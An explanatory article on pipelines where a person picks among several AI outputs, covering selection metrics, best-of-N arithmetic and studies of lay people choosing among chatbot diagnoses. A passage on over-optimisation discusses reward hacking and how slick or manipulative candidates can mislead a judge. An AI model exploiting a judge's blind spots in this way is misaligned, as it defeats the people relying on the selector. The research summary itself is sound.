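# Generate-and-select pipelines with a weak human selector

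## What a generate-and-select pipeline is and who does the selecting

In a generate-and-select pipeline, an AI system produces several outputs for the same task and a person decides which one to use. For example, a café owner who wants a picture for a menu types a description into Midjourney, an image generator, and gets four images back, according to Midjourney's *Getting Started Guide*. She keeps one. Each image is a *candidate*, and the café owner is the *selector*.

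An owner choosing a menu picture is unlikely to go far wrong, because the choice depends mostly on the owner's taste. Selection is harder when candidates can be right or wrong regardless of taste, as with four possible diagnoses, four fixes for a software bug, or four translations into a language the selector can't read. The selector may then pick the right candidate or just the one that looks right, and it is hard for an observer to tell which happened.

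Machine learning researchers call the automated version of this procedure *best-of-N*. As *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) describes it, a system samples multiple candidates, scores each with a proxy (a stand-in for true quality that is easier to obtain) and returns the top scorer. This can improve the output of even an unreliable model without retraining it, because all the extra computing goes into generating and choosing. In the human version, a person's judgement replaces the proxy score.

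Requesting several versions of the same work and choosing one has few precedents in ordinary office life. Reece (2025), a developer trying the feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, remarked that nobody would ask a human assistant to write the same code twice and then choose. A second version would take a person about as much work as the first, while a model needs some extra computing and, if the attempts run in parallel, hardly any extra time.

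The practice has spread to coding tools, image generators and chatbots. Codex will make up to four attempts at a task, according to OpenAI's *Command line options*, and Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a command that runs one task on several models so that the programmer can pick the best result. (Cursor is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Popular image generators typically offer four alternatives per prompt, and the images that users pick can end up in datasets, according to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, occasionally shows two responses side by side and asks which one the user prefers, according to Google's *Feedback*.

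### Picking one, or saying yes and no

The selector either sees several candidates together and picks one, or sees them one at a time and accepts or rejects each.

Picking one of several candidates is more forgiving in one respect, because the selector only has to get their order right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a paper about automated selectors, points out that best-of-N in general relies on the relative ordering of the candidates for one prompt, not on their absolute scores. A person who thinks four mediocre essays are all brilliant will still pick the best one if she ranks them correctly.

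The drawback is that picking one always produces a winner, even from a bad set. In *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, a ChatGPT user described being asked "Which response do you prefer?" when both responses were totally wrong. The user had also been shown pairs that differed only in a capital letter. Even a skilled selector could not have improved the result in either situation.

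A programmer accepts or rejects a candidate when an editor suggests the next line of code and she either takes it or keeps typing. A reviewer does the same with a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared codebase that someone must approve before it goes in. This kind of selector can refuse everything, which protects against a set with no good candidates. But she has no other candidate beside it for comparison, which makes flaws harder to notice, so she needs her own standard for what is good enough, and that standard can slip during the day.

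Many real uses fall between the two. A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer may keep asking for another until one satisfies her, so the number of candidates depends on how long she is willing to keep asking. If the model cannot do the task at all, a user who sometimes mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will eventually accept a wrong answer if she keeps asking.

### Why a selector can be weak

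A *weak selector* is someone who often can't tell a right candidate from a wrong one on a particular task. A tax lawyer may be a strong selector among four readings of a tax rule but a weak one among four explanations of her own chest pain.

The obvious cause of a selector's weakness is lack of knowledge. Suppose a parent compares four fluent accounts of a child's rash, each naming a different condition. He has never seen three of the conditions. He can check whether an account mentions the fever and whether it reads sensibly, but a wrong account can pass both checks.

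A selector who has the necessary knowledge can still be weak for lack of time. Suppose a senior engineer could find the fault in any of four long patches if she had an afternoon for each, but she has only twenty minutes for all four. She reads the parts that usually break and skims the rest. *Best-of-Evidence* describes a similar mismatch in automated checking, where the selector must choose a whole output but the checks cover only pieces of it, and a single report may contain one correct claim and one unsupported finding. If the engineer happens to check only the sound half of a patch, she will approve the faulty half too.

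Sometimes nobody can know which option is best when the choice is made. A marketing director with thirty years' experience and a free week still has to choose among four campaign ideas before any of them has run. The three she rejects never run, so if the chosen one does tolerably well, she will count it a success and have no way to learn whether another would have done twice as well. Experience doesn't improve judgement much when feedback is this limited.

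An expert can be a weak selector because they lack time or can't see the outcomes, and often for both reasons. A doctor with ten minutes per patient and a biopsy result due next week has both problems. The remedy depends on the cause. Replacing the parent with a dermatologist would help with the rash, but a more eminent marketing director would probably choose little better than the current one. A small trial of all four campaigns might help a lot.

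### The measures, on one example

Suppose an organisation has 100 tasks, and for each of them an AI system produces four candidates. A person picks one candidate per task. Afterwards someone with the time and the means checks all 400 candidates and marks each one right or wrong. The results are invented, but not outlandish:

| Who or what chooses | Right, out of 100 tasks | Gain over random pick | Gain over machine's first choice | Share of headroom captured, measured from random pick |
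|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 55 | 0 | −7 | 0% |
| The selector | 60 | +5 | −2 | 17% |
| Machine's first choice | 62 | +7 | 0 | 23% |
| A perfect selector (the ceiling) | 85 | +30 | +23 | 100% |

The *ceiling* is the share of tasks for which at least one candidate is right, here 85%. On the other 15 tasks all four candidates are wrong, so every selector fails on them. The *random-pick baseline* is how often a candidate picked at random from the four would be right. Here it is 55%, since 220 of the 400 candidates are right. The *machine's first choice* is the candidate the system would deliver if no person chose, typically the one it ranks highest.

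*Selection gain* is how much more often the selector's pick is right than a stated baseline's. This selector's gain is 5 points relative to random picking and −2 points relative to the machine's first choice. (With only 100 tasks, a 2-point difference could easily be luck, but this example treats the figures as exact.) The *share of headroom captured* is that gain divided by the distance from the same baseline to the ceiling. Random picking is 85 − 55 = 30 points below the ceiling, so she captures 5/30, or 17%. The machine's first choice is 23 points below the ceiling, so her share is −2/23, or about −9%.

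Of her 40 wrong picks, 15 were unavoidable because no candidate was right. On the other 25 tasks, she passed over a right candidate. She may have guessed on some of these because nothing looked convincing and she had to pick something. The rest were *plausible errors*, wrong candidates that looked right to her. These matter most because adding candidates can raise the ceiling on her accuracy but also supply more plausible errors.

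*Anchoring* is the influence of the machine's order or default on the selector's judgement. Suppose the system lists its highest-ranked candidate first, and that candidate is right on 62 of 100 tasks. The selector takes it on 80 tasks and departs from it on 20. Five of the departures turn a wrong result into a right one, seven turn a right result into a wrong one, and eight make no difference, so she scores 62 + 5 − 7 = 60. These totals don't show whether she agreed with the machine on the other 80 tasks through judgement or anchoring. Anchoring isn't always harmful. Her departures lowered her score overall, so anchoring strong enough to prevent them all would have raised it. A machine can also influence the selector in ways other than order. Cursor announced that in its version of best-of-N, a parent agent comments on the competing results before the user picks.

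For the accept-or-reject form, the central measure is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong candidates that a selector approves. If the same person sees the 400 candidates one by one and approves 45 of the 180 wrong ones, her false acceptance rate is 25%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of approved candidates that are wrong. If she also approves 180 of the 220 right candidates, she has approved 225 in total, of which 45, or 20%, are wrong. This second figure depends on the machine as well as on her. If a better machine produced 360 right candidates out of 400, and she approved right and wrong candidates at the same rates as before, only about 3% of the candidates she approved would be wrong, even though she would be no better at spotting errors.

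These measures assume that a candidate is either right or wrong, but they also work with averages when quality comes in degrees. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The ceiling is 0.90, and a random pick averages about 0.74. A selector who takes the second-best candidate gets 0.70, which is worse than the random average. Nearly all the value of choosing here comes from recognising the best candidate. The paper's general condition is therefore that choosing helps when quality varies meaningfully among the candidates and the selector can detect the difference.

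### The choice of baseline

The person in the example scores five points higher than random picking and two points lower than the machine's first choice. Both comparisons are accurate and use the same 100 picks of hers, so someone can report the first to show that human choice adds value or the second to argue for removing the human.

Comparing a selector with random picking is a fair test of whether the selector has any information about which candidates are right. But a person can easily beat random picking just by following the machine's ranking. Someone who always clicked the top candidate without reading anything would be right on 62 tasks, 7 points above random, and would seem to capture 23% of the headroom.

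The decision to keep a human selector should rest on a comparison with what would happen without her. If the system ranks its candidates and would deliver the top one, that candidate is the baseline. Without a ranking, the baseline may be different. According to OpenAI, Codex makes one attempt unless the user asks for more, so the alternative to four attempts and a human choice is often a single attempt. If every attempt comes from the same model with the same settings, a single attempt will be right as often, on average, as a random pick from four. Random picking is then the right comparison, and a gain of five points over it is real, but it has to be weighed against the cost of three more attempts and the time spent reading them.

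When candidates come from different models, it also matters how the selector compares with the strongest model. Suppose three models are right on 70, 50 and 45 of the 100 tasks. Picking among them at random gets 55 right on average. A selector who gets 60 right beats that by five, but a team that knew which model was strongest could have used it for every task and got 70 right without a selector.

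## How selection accuracy and the number of candidates determine the result

An organisation can try to improve the results of a generate-and-select pipeline by generating more candidates or by finding a selector with better judgement. Simple arithmetic gives the effect of each change, and the calculation differs slightly depending on whether the selector approves candidates one at a time, picks one of two, or picks the best of many.

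### Drawing until the selector approves one

Suppose the selector looks at one candidate at a time and stops at the first one she approves. A share p of the candidates is right. She approves right candidates at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, her false acceptance rate. Of all the candidates she looks at, a share pt is right and wins her approval, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and wins it anyway. The candidate she ends up with is therefore right with probability

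pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula. More draws make it likelier that she approves something, but they don't make the thing she approves any likelier to be right. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.8, the results are:

| False acceptance rate f | Approved candidate is right | Candidates she looks at, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53% | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 1.1 |

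The last selector approves wrong candidates more readily than right ones, so her approval is slight evidence against a candidate. She would do better to take the first candidate without reading it, which would be right 30% of the time. The gain over a random pick equals p(1 − p)(t − f), divided by the share of all candidates she approves. Statisticians call t − f Youden's index. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues found in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) that it determines how much of the possible improvement an imperfect automated checker delivers.

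Rejecting right candidates also lowers accuracy, because each rejection gives a wrong candidate another chance to be accepted. If the first selector's t drops from 0.8 to 0.4, her accuracy falls from 53% to 36%. Doubling her false acceptance rate would have the same effect, because accuracy depends only on the ratio of t to f. A stricter selector with t = 0.4 and f = 0.05 would be right 77% of the time, but she would need to see six or seven candidates on average to accept one.

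When the number of candidates is fixed, the selector may reject them all. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the exact chance of a right answer in this case by multiplying the result above by the chance that the selector approves at least one candidate. The selector with f = 0.3 then delivers a right answer 24% of the time from one candidate, 37% from two, 48% from four and 53% from eight. With one candidate, she does worse than no selection, because she sometimes rejects a right answer and has no other candidate to choose. Iyengar found the same thing with AI agents fixing real software issues. When an agent made one attempt per issue, filtering through an AI checker cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Filtering a single attempt only makes sense if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

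### Why later approvals are less reliable

The formula holds for a single task, or for tasks that are all equally hard. When easy and hard tasks are mixed, drawing more candidates makes the result worse. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with programs written by language models, using unit tests as the selector. Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and check the output.

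Their simplified description of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, has two kinds of task. On the easy ones, 58% of the total, the model's program is right 87% of the time. On the hard ones it is right 13% of the time. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With those values, 100 tasks go like this:

| Attempt | Right programs approved | Wrong programs approved | Tasks still open afterwards |
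|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 11.7 |

Easy tasks get an approved program almost at once, so after one rejection, 83% of the tasks still open are hard. On a hard task, even a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right. From the third attempt on, more wrong programs than right ones pass the tests. The share of approved programs that are right falls from 84% after one attempt to 72% if attempts continue until every task has an approved program.

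The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with the benefit of a right one. If the two are equal, two attempts are best. If the harm is twice the benefit, one is best, and if it is ten times the benefit, the model isn't worth using. In their main experiment, Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 programs per task for a standard set of short programming problems and checked them against a much larger set of tests. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was lower, the best number was much higher for some models. They also found that several weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, no matter how many programs they generated.

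If a person has already rejected two candidates, that is evidence that the task is hard. She should therefore read the third more strictly than the first, even though this is when she is most tempted to settle.

Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass the ordinary tests, and it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A false acceptance rate measured on an older model may therefore be too low for a newer one. Stroebl and colleagues reported more false positives from weaker models, but both findings can be true because they counted the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests pass every right program. With Iyengar's two rates, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are right and 97% of the strong model's, even though each of the strong model's wrong programs is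 about twenty times as likely to pass.

### Picking one of two

When the selector sees two candidates side by side and must take one, she can't go wrong if both are right, which happens with probability p². With probability 2p(1 − p) she faces one right and one wrong candidate, and she picks the right one with accuracy a. Her overall result is p² + 2p(1 − p)a, which rearranges to

p + p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

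Suppose there are two independent candidates, each correct with probability p = 0.3. At least one is correct 51% of the time, which is the ceiling for any selector. When only one is correct, a person with a = 0.6 picks it 60% of the time, so her final choice is correct 34.2% of the time. A machine ranking with a = 0.7 reaches 38.4%. A random pick is correct 30% of the time, and a selector captures a share of 2a − 1 of the gap between that and the ceiling, so the person captures 20% and the machine 40%. An organisation that lets this person overrule this ranking whenever she disagrees loses about four percentage points, even though she selects better than chance.

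Combining a person's judgement with a machine's does not always beat using the machine alone. Suppose the machine is right 70% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On pairs with one right candidate, they disagree with the machine right 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4) and with the person right 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6). The machine is right in 61% of disagreements, so the best policy is to follow it every time, and the person adds nothing unless she can tell which of her own judgements to trust. If there are pairs on which she knows she is right nine times in ten, she should overrule the machine on those and follow it on the rest.

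How the selector compares the candidates can matter as much as what she knows. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested the same AI judge, GPT-5, in two ways on 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses. When the judge scored each response separately from 0 to 100, it gave equal scores to 60% of the pairs. Counting those ties as coin flips, its accuracy was 60.5%, and it captured 21% of the headroom. When asked directly which response was better, it almost never tied, its accuracy was 80.6%, and it captured 61% of the headroom. Both shares agree with 2a − 1. About one pair in fourteen included a deliberately bad response, which inflates the totals, and the advantage of direct comparison was less consistent with four candidates. But a person who gives two drafts seven out of ten has the same problem, and asking her which one she prefers takes no extra effort.

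### Picking the best of many

For essays, designs or plans, quality usually comes in degrees. Suppose that the true and judged quality of the candidates for one task are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and rise together along a straight line, with scatter), with correlation r. The selector takes the candidate she rates highest out of N. On her own scale, that candidate lies as far above average as the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 standard deviations for N = 4. Some of that height is real and some is error in her favour. On average the real part is a fraction r, so the true quality of her pick is r times the expected maximum:

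| Candidates | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | Perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| 31 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |

A judge with r = 0.3 needs about 31 candidates to match what a judge with r = 0.6 gets from four, and a judge with r = 0.2 needs roughly 600. The expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of candidates, N, and never exceeds the square root of 2 ln N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound to limit what any selection strategy can achieve. The gain from selection is directly proportional to r, and the share of headroom captured equals r for any number of candidates.

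Trading accuracy for more candidates looks even worse when the selector has a fixed amount of time. In an hour, she can give four candidates fifteen minutes each or 31 candidates about two minutes each. If hurrying cuts her accuracy r from 0.6 to 0.3, the 27 extra candidates gain her nothing.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that automated judges picked the verified answer less often from a larger set than from a pair. Some of that drop is inevitable, since random guessing also becomes less accurate with more options. But the drop was largest when the judges compared long records of an agent's work, and smaller when they compared finished reports. This is consistent with judges having trouble keeping track of many long candidates.

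The result of selection depends on how well the selector's scores correlate with quality *within* a task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but most of that came from giving higher scores on prompts that tended to get good responses. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge captured 21% of the headroom. That is fairly close to the 27% that the bell-curve model predicts from the within-prompt correlation, and far below the 47% that the overall correlation would imply.

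### Why the selector's favourites matter most

With very many candidates, the winner comes from the small group that the selector likes best, and she may judge that group better or worse than she judges candidates in general. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this for automated checkers and answers that are either right or wrong. It uses the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, a standard plot of how well a test separates two groups. A person's curve plots t, the share of good candidates she approves, against f, the share of bad candidates she approves, as her strictness varies from approving nothing to approving everything.

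They proved that the result depends only on p and this curve. With two candidates, the only feature of the curve that matters is the area under it, which equals a, the accuracy on mixed pairs. With a very large number of candidates, the only feature that matters is the slope at the start of the curve, where she approves only her favourites. That slope is the ratio of t to f at her strictest, and putting it into the first model gives the limit. With p = 0.3, a slope of 4 gives 63% right. A slope of 1 gives 30%, the same as picking at random, even if she separates the candidates she likes less well from one another accurately.

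The area under a selector's ROC curve puts little constraint on the curve's starting slope, so results with a few candidates don't reliably predict results with many. On one school-level maths problem, Dorner and colleagues found that several AI checkers performed almost identically with up to three candidates but very differently with more. They also proved a general result: almost any performance with few candidates is compatible with an eventual success rate anywhere from 0 to 100%. A team therefore can't assume that staff who choose well between two candidates will choose well among twenty.

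Dorner and colleagues also showed that extra candidates never lower the selector's accuracy if a higher rating from her always goes with a better chance of being right. Under that condition, a strict accept-or-reject selector does at least as well as one who picks the best of N, for the same average number of candidates. Extra candidates can lower her accuracy only if, over some range of ratings, the candidates she rates higher are right less often.

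### How more candidates can do harm

Filtering can make polished candidates less likely to be right than plain ones. Suppose half of all candidates are right, half are polished, and polish is unrelated to correctness. Before the selector sees them, a colleague removes the candidates that are neither right nor polished. Three equal groups remain: right and polished, right and plain, and wrong and polished. Two thirds of the candidates are now right. All the plain ones are right, because the wrong plain ones were removed, but only half of the polished ones are.

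After filtering, a selector who always picks the most polished candidate does worse the more candidates she sees. A candidate drawn at random is right 67% of the time, but her pick is right 56% of the time from two candidates and 51% from four, approaching 50% as the number grows. Her preference would have done no harm before the filter, when polish was uninformative, but now it removes almost all of the filter's gain as candidates are added.

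The same thing happens with graded quality. Suppose quality and polish are independent and normally distributed, and a filter keeps the tenth of candidates with the highest sum of the two. Among the survivors, quality and polish have a correlation of −0.71. If a selector gives polish twice the weight of quality, her judgement correlates +0.45 with quality in the original pool and −0.29 in the filtered one. When quality and polish vary equally, her judgement correlates negatively with quality once the relative weight she puts on polish, multiplied by the size of the negative correlation between them, exceeds 1. The quality of a random survivor averages 1.24 standard deviations above the original mean, while that of her favourite of four averages about 1.07. When she chooses from more than about twenty survivors, her favourite is again better on average than a random pick, because the most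 appealing candidate in a large set is usually high in both quality and polish.

More candidates can also do harm without any filter, if the selector's errors are occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated judged quality as true quality plus an independent error and studied how true quality changes as the required score rises. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.) If the errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare, as with a bell curve, true quality can keep rising without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed but true quality is not, true quality falls back to the average of the unselected candidates.

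*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post about the same model, gives an intuitive explanation. A very high score most likely comes from good quality combined with a lucky error if both follow bell curves, but if the error has heavy tails, it most likely comes from one very large error, and quality need not contribute.

A crude example shows how adding candidates can first improve the result and then worsen it. Suppose a selector has r = 0.6, and one candidate in a hundred impresses her so much that she always picks it, although its quality is only average. Her pick is on average 0.59 standard deviations above the mean with four candidates and 0.92 with twenty. With a hundred candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is of this kind, and the average falls to 0.55. With 500, it is practically zero.

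One reader of the post objected that doing no better than a random pick is hardly catastrophic, but that floor depends on the judge's errors being independent of quality. Another reader found independence implausible, since a manipulative text doesn't mislead a judge at random. If the candidates that most impress the judge are worse than average, as slick and confident wrong answers may well be, the result is worse than a random pick. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice, and they give the example of a judge who is erratic about middling candidates but perfectly accurate about very good and very bad ones. Under heavy selection, her top-rated candidates are overrated middling ones, and the average quality of her picks drops back to that of a random pick.

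Researchers have seen this rise and fall in automated systems and call it over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which one AI model stood in for human judgement and a second learned to imitate the first. As the system optimised harder for the second model's score, the first model's score rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the open models they examined, so they suspect that errors linked to quality, rather than heavy tails, caused the fall.

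*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-N, but it occurs only under certain conditions. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), results can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover, as in the example with the top tenth.

### Dividing effort between candidates and checking

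With a fixed budget, each extra candidate leaves less for checking. Iyengar built a planner, SPLIT, that chooses how to divide the budget between generating and checking, based on a small pilot in which someone has marked the candidates right or wrong. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

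Extra candidates often help less than expected because attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. One model solved 27% of a set of maths problems on an average try. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61% because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. Mixing in a second model raised success by 1.6 points, rather than the 5 expected if the models failed independently, because both failed on the same problems.

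For the same reason, extra checking does not always help. It helps when the checkers make different mistakes, but on a set of competition maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so the ratio of t to f fell slightly. The best attainable result fell on 61% of the problems, but its average and the measured success rate barely changed. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra verdicts helped by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 with 64.

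How strict the selector should be also depends on the number of candidates. For the software agents, the planner used no checker with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a strict one with four or more. A human reviewer could likewise be stricter when there are more candidates.

### From automated checkers to people

Nearly all these measurements come from automated checkers, but the formulas also apply when t and f describe a person. If a person approves some wrong candidates however strict she is, extra candidates can't lift her results above the limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe. The results of Dorner and colleagues apply to any selector that gives each candidate a fixed rating. The measured values don't transfer to people, whose rates may be far better or worse than a unit test's. None of these studies measured how often people make the enormous errors that heavy tails require.

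The formulas' assumptions hold less well when the selector is a person. The formulas treat candidates for the same task as independent draws, but four drafts from one model may all be based on the same misreading of the request. The selector then has fewer than four real alternatives, and she may take the repetition as evidence that the misreading is correct.

The formulas also assume that the selector's rating of a candidate doesn't depend on what else she has seen. A unit test gives the same result each time it is run on a candidate, but a person may rate a decent draft highly after three bad ones or favor whichever candidate the machine lists first.

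People also get tired, and can accept more wrong candidates as they go. Suppose the false acceptance rate of the selector in the first table starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 over the next three candidates. If she stops at the first candidate she approves, it is right 44% of the time, compared with 53% if her rate stays at 0.3. If she reaches the fourth candidate and approves it, it is less likely to be right than one picked at random. So the number of candidates affects how much to trust her approval, which isn't true of the unit test.

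A human selector also has options that the models don't include. She can run the program, look up a reference, ask the machine why two candidates differ, or combine the good parts of two candidates. She can also decide after two failures that the machine can't do the task, and do the work herself.

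## Lay people choosing among a chatbot's suggested diagnoses

When someone describes symptoms to a chatbot, it often names several possible conditions, and the person, who usually has no medical training, has to decide which to take seriously. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on how urgently to seek care, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

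Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), ran a randomised experiment that shows at what point right answers are lost in such conversations. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate, and their combined lists served as the marking key.

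The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to play the patient in up to two scenarios each. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (models from OpenAI, Meta and Cohere). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named all the conditions they thought relevant to that choice. An answer counted as right if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list. Each group supplied 600 answers.

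### Where the right answers went

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the conversations for every condition that the chatbots had mentioned. This gives the share of cases with at least one relevant condition at three stages:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
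| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points are lost between the first and second stages, and at least 34 more between the second and third. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people with chatbots, which gives the control group a success rate of around 45%.

Part of the gap between the models and the people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one match, so a longer list had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Misgrading is a less likely explanation, because when the researchers checked 200 automatically graded answers by hand, they found only two correct answers marked wrong and two wrong answers marked correct.

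Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, although its lead in conversation could be due to chance. Its users then named the fewest relevant conditions of any group. A buyer who compared the three models' solo scores would have learned little about which one would help users most.

Participants had less to gain from the chatbots when choosing what action to take. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time and participants 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control group. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reports average scores on such decisions of 58% to 70% for language models and 47% to 62% for lay people. Someone who always followed a chatbot might gain ten percentage points in accuracy.

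### How well participants chose

The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did less than five percentage points better than random picking would have. The confidence intervals of the two percentages don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be pure luck. But if everything on the final lists came from the chatbots, participants were only about 1.2 times as likely to keep a right suggestion as a wrong one.

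The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, which sets the upper limit for participants choosing among its suggestions. If each listed condition counts as one pick, participants achieved roughly a seventh of the possible improvement over random picking.

These estimates are rough because participants could add conditions of their own. A correct guess from someone who ignored the chatbot would raise the 38.7%, while a wrong guess added to the chatbot's best suggestion would lower it. Participants may therefore have been better or worse at choosing than the ratio of 1.2 implies.

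The instructions also make the percentage hard to interpret. Participants had to name *all* the relevant conditions, with no penalty for wrong extras. A careful person who couldn't decide between migraine and meningitis would sensibly write down both, and at least one of them might then count as wrong even though she had made no error of judgement. Some conversations must also have contained only one suggestion, and including them makes selection look weaker than it was where people had a real choice.

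The drop between the second and third stages is stronger evidence. Even if every right final answer came from a chatbot, participants named a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations in which the chatbot had mentioned one. In the rest, they rejected it, forgot it or never recognised it as important. These figures don't show whether participants would have done better by copying whichever condition the chatbot presented as most likely.

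### What participants left out

A better selector could not have recovered the first 26 points, because the chatbot suggested no relevant condition in those conversations. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but the other nine never did.

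The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes two participants who played the same patient, who had a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot told him to go to an emergency room. The other didn't mention this, and the chatbot suggested that he had a migraine or tension headache and should rest in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, but a lay person has no reason to think the answer matters so much.

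The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 transcripts, the chatbot began with a right answer and added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". These errors can keep the right condition out of the conversation or mix it with wrong ones.

The transcripts offer anecdotal evidence of how people chose. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms and later used them to test the chatbot's suggestions, a clever way to check a diagnosis without medical knowledge. A third noticed that the chatbot had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it to the right conclusion.

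### Judging advice when researchers enter the symptoms

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 lay people in Germany a real patient's written description of symptoms and asked whether it called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and answered again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave out information and only had to judge the advice.

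ChatGPT's advice made almost no difference to accuracy, with 54.8% of participants right before seeing it and 54.2% afterwards. With Ada, the share rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases, about 70%, so its users scored fairly close to what they would have if they had always followed its advice. Most of the difference came from cases that did not need a doctor. Participants recognised 13.1% of these before seeing Ada's advice and 36.9% afterwards, while with ChatGPT the figure fell from 16.3% to 8.1%.

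The paper also reports how often people accepted correct advice and resisted wrong advice, but those counts don't match its totals. It lists 170 people who were wrong at first and then got correct advice from Ada, even though only about 141 people in the Ada group were wrong at first. The before-and-after scores are more reliable.

Interviews with 24 other people suggest why Ada may have been easier to use. Ada stated how many people out of 100 with such symptoms had each condition, and one participant went with the most likely. If such numbers are accurate, they let a lay person choose without medical knowledge. A participant who used ChatGPT had been fairly sure that the case wasn't urgent, but became confused when the worst diagnoses came first. Several people dealt with such conflicts by deciding to see a doctor quickly.

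Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that symptom-assessment software can help. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of people's intentions and the care they actually sought. Users of an AI symptom-assessment platform became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately.

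### Too much trust or too little

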